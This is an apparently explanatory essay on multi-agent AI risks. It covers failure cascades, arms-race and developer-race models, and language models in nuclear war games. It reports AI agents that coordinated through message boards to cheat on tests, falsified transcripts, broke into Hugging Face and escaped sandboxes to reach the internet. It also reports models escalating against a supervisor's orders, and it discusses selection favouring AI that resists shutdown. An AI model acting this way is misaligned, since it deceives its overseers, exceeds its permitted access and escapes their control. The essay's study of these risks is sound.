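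The incident comes close to the removal test described earlier. OpenAI shut down the first message board on 5 July, and agents built another within about a day of the tests resuming. This looks like a robust agent-agnostic process. However, OpenAI says the agents that built the new board had been trained while the old one existed. They may have learned the habit in training, in which case the same disposition survived in new agents. The board's main coordinators had stopped running by the morning of 12 July, and the attack then slowed. But many other agents had stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped them cheat, so the slowdown doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators.

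The agents also did things they recognised as wrong, so the failure wasn't purely structural. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, focused on 7–13 July, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

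### Cascades and shared blind spots

In a cascade, one failure causes others, which cause more in turn. Suppose each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average. A single fault then leads to about five failures in total, including the first, before the cascade dies out. If each causes 1.2, the tenth round brings about six new failures and the fiftieth about nine thousand. Faster agents would not change these numbers, but they would leave less time to stop the cascade.

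*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on Bruce Schneier's website, presents a fictional cascade of failures set in 2028. A large internet provider fails, and its customers' AI agents automatically rent computers from other companies. The agents at those companies mistake the rush for an attack and lock new customers out. Businesses then switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power companies order blackouts. The story shows how agents could each respond sensibly to what they see and still pass the problem on in a new form.

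*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "destabilising dynamics" for the wider danger that systems adapting to one another will produce harmful feedback or become unpredictable. It lists feedback loops, such as the simple case of the Amazon prices, and cyclic behaviour, such as the steady swing at the limit of the delay model. It also lists chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, and phase transitions, where a small change in conditions suddenly alters how the whole system behaves. The last item is "distributional shift", where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, which can happen because other systems have adapted. Chaos and phase transitions are especially hard to react to in time because there may be little warning.

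Automated reviewers could shorten the correction delay from days to seconds. When OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' records from the Hugging Face incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI uses this system in its products but had not applied it to these tests.

A fast reviewer is little use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, independent models would agree about a third of the time when both were wrong. The largest and most accurate models shared errors most often, and models from different companies shared them too.

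Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous action in ten. All three will miss one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if their blind spots are identical. In the delay model, shared blind spots reduce the strength of the correction, c. If c fell from 2 to 0.9 in the faster system, where r is 1, the deviation would grow even without a delay.

Gradient Institute recommends a mix of checks, including human review, fixed rules and models with different training. Human review would bring back much of the delay. Fixed rules can be both fast and independent of the model, as the five-second pause in Chicago was, but whoever writes them has to know in advance what to look for.

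## Arms races between states and fast military escalation

No one can stop two hostile states at the same moment, as the Chicago exchange could stop buyers and sellers. The states' rivalry also usually begins long before any crisis, while each is still trying to protect itself.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Suppose a state buys missiles because it fears an invasion. Its neighbour can't tell whether the missiles are meant for defence or attack, so it buys some too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

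The dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then build defenses, such as fortresses, without alarming others. Much military AI can be used for both defense and attack. A program that finds flaws in software can help a state repair its own networks or break into another state's, and a swarm of drones can guard a border or cross it. A software update could change what the drones do without any change visible to satellites.

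### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his model of two rival countries, A and B:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning how much a country's existing arms slow its further arming, mainly because of their cost. He called g and h "grievance", meaning reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's current arsenal, such as an old hostility.

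Suppose B acquires one extra unit of arms. A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B then adds another (k/a) × (l/b) units. If this product is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race settles down. The condition for stability is therefore that ab is greater than kl.

In this example, both countries have a fatigue of 0.5 a year and a grievance of 1, and they start with equal arms. The table varies only the strength of their reaction.

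| Reaction (k and l) | Level at which both settle | Course of the race |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 10 | Half the remaining gap closes about every 7 years |
| **0.45** | 20 | Half the remaining gap closes about every 14 years |
| **0.5** | Never | Each country adds one unit a year without end |
| **0.55** | Never | Growth approaches 5% a year |

Raising reaction from 0.4 to 0.45 doubles the final level of arms, and raising it again to 0.5 removes the limit. Doubling the grievance terms, g and h, would also double the final level, but greater grievance could never turn a stable race into a runaway one.

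Stability depends on how strongly both countries react. If A reacts at 0.4 and B at 0.6, the race still settles, but at very high levels, 90 for A and 110 for B. If A alone then cuts its reaction to 0.3, the levels fall to about 11 and 16. One country's restraint can help both, at least in a model that leaves out the risk of being conquered. More rivals make stability harder to achieve. If three countries each react to every rival at 0.3, any two of them would settle on their own, since 0.3 is less than 0.5. With all three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 0.6, which is too high for the race to settle.

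AI could change several of these terms. If it helped states design and build weapons in months rather than years, k and l would rise. An equal rise in fatigue would offset this, but fatigue depends on budgets and voters, which may not speed up. If AI also made weapons cheaper, fatigue would fall. With reaction at 0.4, a fall in fatigue from 0.5 to 0.45 again doubles the final level from 10 to 20.

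Better information about a rival's arms could slow an arms race or speed it up. If both governments overestimate each other's arms by a quarter, a reaction of 0.4 has the same effect as one of 0.5, and a race that would have settled at 10 never settles. More accurate intelligence could correct that mistake, but it could also reveal weapons that a government would otherwise have missed, giving it more to react to.

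The model's record on real arms races is weak. Richardson tested it on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race, but Smith notes that a powerful arms industry in each country could produce the same curve even if neither government reacted to the other. Most surveys of later research find limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers can also try different measures and periods until the equations fit. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for working out which changes would matter than for forecasting a particular race.

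### When detection systems fail

An arms race takes years, while escalation, in which a confrontation becomes more violent step by step, can take days or minutes. Either can happen without the other. Two states with small, stable arsenals may still be in danger if whichever fires first could destroy the other's weapons, and a runaway race could end in bankruptcy instead of war. Richardson noted that historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or merely reflect the hostility that does.

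Critch's "Flash War" stories, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describe escalation between two countries that each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each system automatically retaliates with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, each country appoints people to watch the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate in the same way. A system again malfunctions and misinforms them, with the same result.

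According to Critch, these wars share a cause, which is that countries deter major threats with major threats. He accepts that one could also call the wars accidents, and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a faulty detector is only this dangerous because the countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. A slower war would give people more chances to make peace, though he thinks it could still end in extinction.

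Past false alarms suggest that human involvement matters more than the stories imply. The political scientist Nathan Orlando gives two examples in an article in the journal *Survival*, which RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises in Russian. In October 1960 a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway, and the station corrected the error before anyone told the American president. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and treated the warning as false.

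The people in version 1b follow the machine's output and their orders, while Petrov used his own judgement. Suppose a warning system raises one convincing false alarm every ten years. If officers recognise nine out of ten as false, a mistaken war happens once a century on average. If they have time to recognise only half, it happens once every 20 years, and with no officers, it happens every ten years. Deterrence by threat creates the danger in each case, but human judgement can reduce it a great deal.

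People may have less time for such judgement. Orlando says that a Cold War missile could take up to 30 minutes to arrive, but hypersonic weapons might leave as little as three. Some experts therefore want an AI "dead hand" that would retaliate even if the normal chain of command had failed. Its main attraction is that the threat can become more credible, because an enemy could not hope for someone to hesitate. But a false alarm can also become more dangerous, because nobody could use the discretion that Petrov did.

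### Language models in crisis games

Unlike the machines in the Flash War, which only detect and retaliate, language models can also advise, bargain and bluff. Researchers have tested how they behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. In an early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let models negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models showed some initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. The same paper describes a 2025 test of 12 newer models with similar results. Better reasoning did not solve the problem, and models launched nuclear strikes even against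 a supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of these levels. "Tactical" weapons are for use on the battlefield, while "strategic" strikes hit the enemy's homeland.

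| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including alerts and threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

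The rules partly explain this, because whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Escalating was therefore a reasonable way to try to win. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from such accidents, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The sample is also small, with each model playing only 14 sides, so a single game could move a model's percentages by 7 points.

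Payne's results also suggest that escalation depends partly on which agents are involved. In one scenario about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. A robust agent-agnostic process would have led to the same outcome whichever models played. Circumstances mattered too, as GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, although those games also differed in other ways.

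In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the models the same and changed one condition at a time. Four models played 320 short games in which each player chose every round whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in conflict. Adding a third player raised this to 81.3%, while letting two players exchange messages lowered it to 42.5%. When two players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in conflict. Restraint in the last round can't earn future cooperation, so a player expects an attack then. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

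The models may have attacked so often because Chupilkin's instructions ranked attacking a peaceful rival above mutual peace, as in the prisoner's dilemma. States that preferred peace and would attack only out of fear might fight less. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the 65% itself. Chupilkin also warns against applying his results directly to states.

The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random answers would have given 40%. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

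This looks far more restrained than Payne's 95%, partly because the two figures measure different things. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, the choice of models or the way a crisis builds over many turns.

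Inconsistency may be as serious a problem as aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

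None of these experiments shows how a real command would behave. The models played leaders or answered exam-like questions, whereas a military staff would check a model's advice and combine it with other information. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether their models are more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. A more direct test would be to give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

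### Would a capable AI warn its leaders?

The researcher Carl Shulman responded to Critch's Flash War scenario by arguing that an AI capable enough for leaders to trust with such decisions could also forecast the disaster. It would warn them, and they would have strong reason to listen. If he is right, leaders will tend to give this authority to the AI systems least likely to lead them into an unexpected war.

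One reply is that leaders may misjudge how competent an AI is in this domain. They can check its work on supply routes or satellite images against what happens, but they have no record of nuclear wars on which to test it, so good results elsewhere could give them false confidence. Just before a nuclear attack in one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

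A correct warning might not be enough either. In another game, Claude recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply, because it thought backing down would invite pressure from every rival. A human leader could reason the same way after hearing an accurate forecast. The warning would help most if both governments believed it and had a way to de-escalate together.

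Shulman's objection is also weaker when applied to simple machines. A government might automate retaliation because it has only three minutes to respond, even if it doesn't think the system is wise. Simple systems can also raise false alarms, as the radar in Greenland did when it registered the Moon as an attack.

### What governments do now

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. China made its commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. Russia inherited the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, now usually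 called Perimeter, as a former American arms-control official notes in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

Agreement on firmer rules has been harder to reach. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The same outlet, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Russia, China and the United States are seeking an agreement on the subject in talks around the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Any agreement would be difficult to verify because software, unlike missile silos, can't be monitored by satellite.

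The existing pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI is spreading mostly through the work that comes before that decision. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear operations are currently a low priority for AI in the US Department of Defense. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical investigation in The New Republic, describes growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's missile launch and disable the weapons beforehand. Even if a person makes every decision to fire a nuclear weapon, that person could be responding to an AI's prediction. Left of launch operations also threaten the other side's ability to strike back, which deterrence depends on.

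Outside nuclear command, a company has set some of the limits on military use of AI. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that Claude, combined with the Pentagon's Maven system, is used daily across most of the American military. In February 2026 Claude's developer, Anthropic, refused to let the Department of Defense use it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance, but another supplier could still provide software for those uses.

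## Races between AI developers

When Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude, it risked losing the work to a less cautious company. A developer that spends longer on safety runs a similar risk. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch counts the "race to the bottom" on safety among AI companies as an agent-agnostic process, because any company that keeps its standards falls behind. How far standards fall depends on how hostile the rivals are, how close the race is and what the rivals know about each other.

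### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

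A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s and the follower accepts second place, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. Overtaking therefore pays if

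s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The highest level of safety the leader can sustain is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. If it tried to be safer, the follower would cut its precautions to get ahead, the leader would do the same in response, and this would continue until the leader reached that level. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

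The table shows the result for a lead of 0.1.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1 | 90% |
| **0.2** | 0.5 | 50% |
| **0.1** | 1 | 0% |

Halving the enmity between developers improves safety as much as doubling the leader's lead. A small lead is enough for complete safety if the follower would be almost as happy to see the leader succeed as to succeed itself.

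### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ (mu). A high µ means capability matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk when teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even their own. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so capability can make twice as much difference as safety, and e = 1, so the rivals are as hostile as the model allows.

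| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | Chance of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, including its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But they can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of several teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

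Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But a merger might not remove every reason to hurry, because a single firm could still be impatient for future profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this impatience from the contest between firms, and treats disregard for the risk imposed on others as a third cause of haste.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Cutting a few precautions then has only a small chance of changing who wins, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind can be sure that those precautions affect the outcome.

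However, disaster is sometimes less likely when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72% if each knows only its own capability but 35% if each knows both. When enmity is low, a modest lead makes the leading team safe if that team knows it is ahead.

### When knowing a rival's position helps

Knowing who is ahead could also calm a race, if it shows that the winner is no longer in much doubt. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that either can be true, depending largely on how much luck is involved. In the earlier model the highest score always wins. They instead give team A this chance of beating team B:

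P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B)))

Here k is a team's score, exp is the exponential function, and m is "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead in score wins the race. A team gains less by giving up safety when the race is less decisive. Suppose two teams have equal scores and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only about 52%. If m is 6, it rises to 65%, and if m is 50, to over 99%.

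When rivals know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close give up more safety. In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second effect makes public knowledge riskier than private knowledge only in more decisive races, where m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer.

They find historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it hurried to catch up. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing. By 1961 the Americans had 40 of these missiles and the Soviets had 4, so accurate information might have slowed the build-up. In October 1957, accurate information sped up the space race, when the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed the Americans that they were behind. President Eisenhower gave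 priority to a satellite programme that had suffered repeated delays, and the first American satellite was launched four months after Sputnik.

These examples illustrate the model but don't test it well, because they show how quickly each country built its technology but not how much safety it gave up. It is also hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. Companies that release a good model a few months late can still find customers, which suggests that a small lead doesn't shut out competitors. That could change if AI systems became able to improve themselves, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

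### Racing or pacing

In the models so far, each side also chooses its safety level once. A real company can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate between the two. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both firms to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

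Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they slowed down enough for safety work to keep up. If racing also carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both would gain by slowing down together, because the risk they avoided would outweigh the growth they gave up. But each could gain even more by pulling ahead while the other waited, so mutual restraint might not last.

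Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and that racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high. Between these levels, both racing and restraint can last, so what each firm expects the other to do matters. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. If players must commit to always being safe or always being unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92%. Between those levels, either can last. The exact percentages depend on the game's payoffs, and real developers may face quite different payoffs.

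The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, but a disaster would also harm everyone else. So they may keep racing at a level of risk the public would find far too high.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an understanding to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about information because the teams in their model can't make restraint depend on what others do. Knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous when rivals are close and hostile, small leads decide the race, and neither side can credibly promise to slow down if the other does. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge can support cooperation, though they would need a way to verify that both were cooperating.

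### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big enough lead makes the race completely safe, because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But the follower may still take enormous risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that when the higher score always wins, the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), the follower takes no precautions, however far behind it is. If it tests or releases its system anyway, the leader's caution won't be enough to protect everyone.

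Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the chance of disaster depends on both sides' safety. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, sharing responsibility equally can halve the level of safety that each chooses. Each side still loses as much speed by being careful, but its care now does only half as much to prevent a disaster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when a country that is behind would deploy a risky technology. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, it deploys only if it catches up. A capable and very hostile country has more reason to take the risk while still behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap between the countries lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Trying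 to make AI safe by helping a careful developer get further ahead could therefore backfire if its rivals were desperate to stop it from winning.

### Aviation and the race to the top

Competition doesn't always wear down safety. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examines the aviation industry, where fierce competition had not led to a general decline in safety standards. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a measured approach that began with less critical uses. Critch cites Hunt's study to make the point that races to the top also happen.

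Aircraft makers usually have strong commercial reasons to be careful. A crash frightens customers, and regulators must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. A manufacturer also can't expect to control the whole market by finishing a few months early. In terms of the race models, a manufacturer that cuts corners gains little and risks large losses.

The aviation industry has still had serious failures. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and inadequate testing and pilot training contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's losses were large and easy to trace, which gave it and its rivals a reason to correct the problem. Harm from an AI system may be harder to trace. Hunt also notes that AI developers update their products faster and that machine-learning models are harder to understand than conventional software.

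Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company tries to start a race to the top in AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. This could work even without regulation, since skilled researchers are scarce. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. If so, a company's example could improve safety practices, but its success could leave less time to find out whether they are good enough.

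### What the developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This fits the race models well, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. But Anthropic's behaviour was more mixed than the policy change suggests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts Amodei's later statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of its several-month lead.

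In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, and warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction, according to an Axios column in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

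These appeals contradict the theory less than they might seem to. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would welcome a rule that made them both careful, even though each would rush without it. A company can keep racing while sincerely wanting everyone to slow down. It might also want rules for less noble reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could afford the costs.

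An actual pause is stronger evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because the company gives something up whether or not its rivals follow. Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, and OpenAI paused training twice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

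In September, OpenAI paused training after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

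The September pause seems to have led to real improvements. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training, and it decided for itself when it was safe enough to do so. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. However, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

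Both pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI and could have caused it much greater losses if repeated. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm may race ahead of safety and then wait for safety to catch up. It is less like a race in which every firm keeps cutting precautions until almost none remain.

Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and by the company's account it was not a response to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. That would be a considerable sacrifice, but in Armstrong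 and colleagues' model a leader can also give up some of its lead for safety. A delay by a company that knew it was behind would be harder to reconcile with the model.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can confirm when training begins. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors on 26 October, where it listed slower progress as a business risk. False statements there could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, which suggests it limited the delay's immediate effect on sales.

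Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may roughly indicate how much competition limits what one company will do alone. It could also be because he sees the 14-day rule as an experiment and expects the danger to grow as AI gets better at building its successors.

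In early December, Anthropic's delay was still running, and it was too soon to know whether the company would extend it if the safety work was unfinished in January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that keeping the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Lifland is right about the time needed, even a company that used its entire lead for safety work would lose that lead long before the work was done.

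## Selection among many competitors

The races between states and between AI developers involve a few rivals that watch one another and could agree to slow down. A market can have thousands of competitors, and its overall behaviour can change even if none of them changes its own. Suppose ten of a thousand equally large shops use an AI sales assistant that exaggerates, and this helps them grow faster than the rest. Even if no shop ever switches assistants, those ten will make a growing share of all sales, so customers will hear more exaggeration without anyone having decided that they should.

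This is an example of selection, in which traits that help their bearers survive or expand become more common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Competitors must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and the differences must affect how fast competitors spread (unequal success). None of these conditions requires genes, so selection can also act on companies, ideas and software.

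### How a rare trait takes over

Let p be the share of a market held by competitors with some trait, and suppose they grow faster than the rest by δ (delta) a year. The rule is then:

ln(p/(1−p)) rises by δ each year

The ratio p/(1−p) compares the bearers' share with everyone else's. If the others grow at rate r and the bearers at r + δ, this ratio grows at rate δ, so its natural logarithm rises by δ a year. The general growth rate r cancels out, so selection works the same way in a boom and a slump.

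| Share at the start | Years to reach half with a 5% advantage | Years to reach half with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 92 | 9 |
| **0.01%** | 184 | 18 |

Making the trait a hundred times rarer only doubles the time it needs. The size of the advantage matters much more.

The share rises by about δ × p × (1−p) a year. With a 5% advantage, a trait held by 1% of the market gains about 0.05 percentage points in the first year, but once it holds about half the market, it gains about 1.25 points a year. People may therefore not notice a harmful trait until it is spreading quickly.

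### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Customers will give them different jobs, goals and limits. Developers will build new systems by adjusting old ones, reusing training data and imitating rivals. People will keep and copy whichever systems seem to work best. Generations could also be very short. If a trait has a 5% advantage in each generation, it takes 92 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half. That is 92 years if companies replace their software once a year, but less than two years if they replace it weekly.

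From here he argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. One premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its system not to get caught. The two systems may behave alike most of the time, but the second can also commit a crime when it is profitable and hard to detect. A system that is difficult to switch off is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to replace.

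Selection can produce altruism too. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who may return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, because AI systems would have more in common with one another than with us, and the most advanced ones would gain little from our help.

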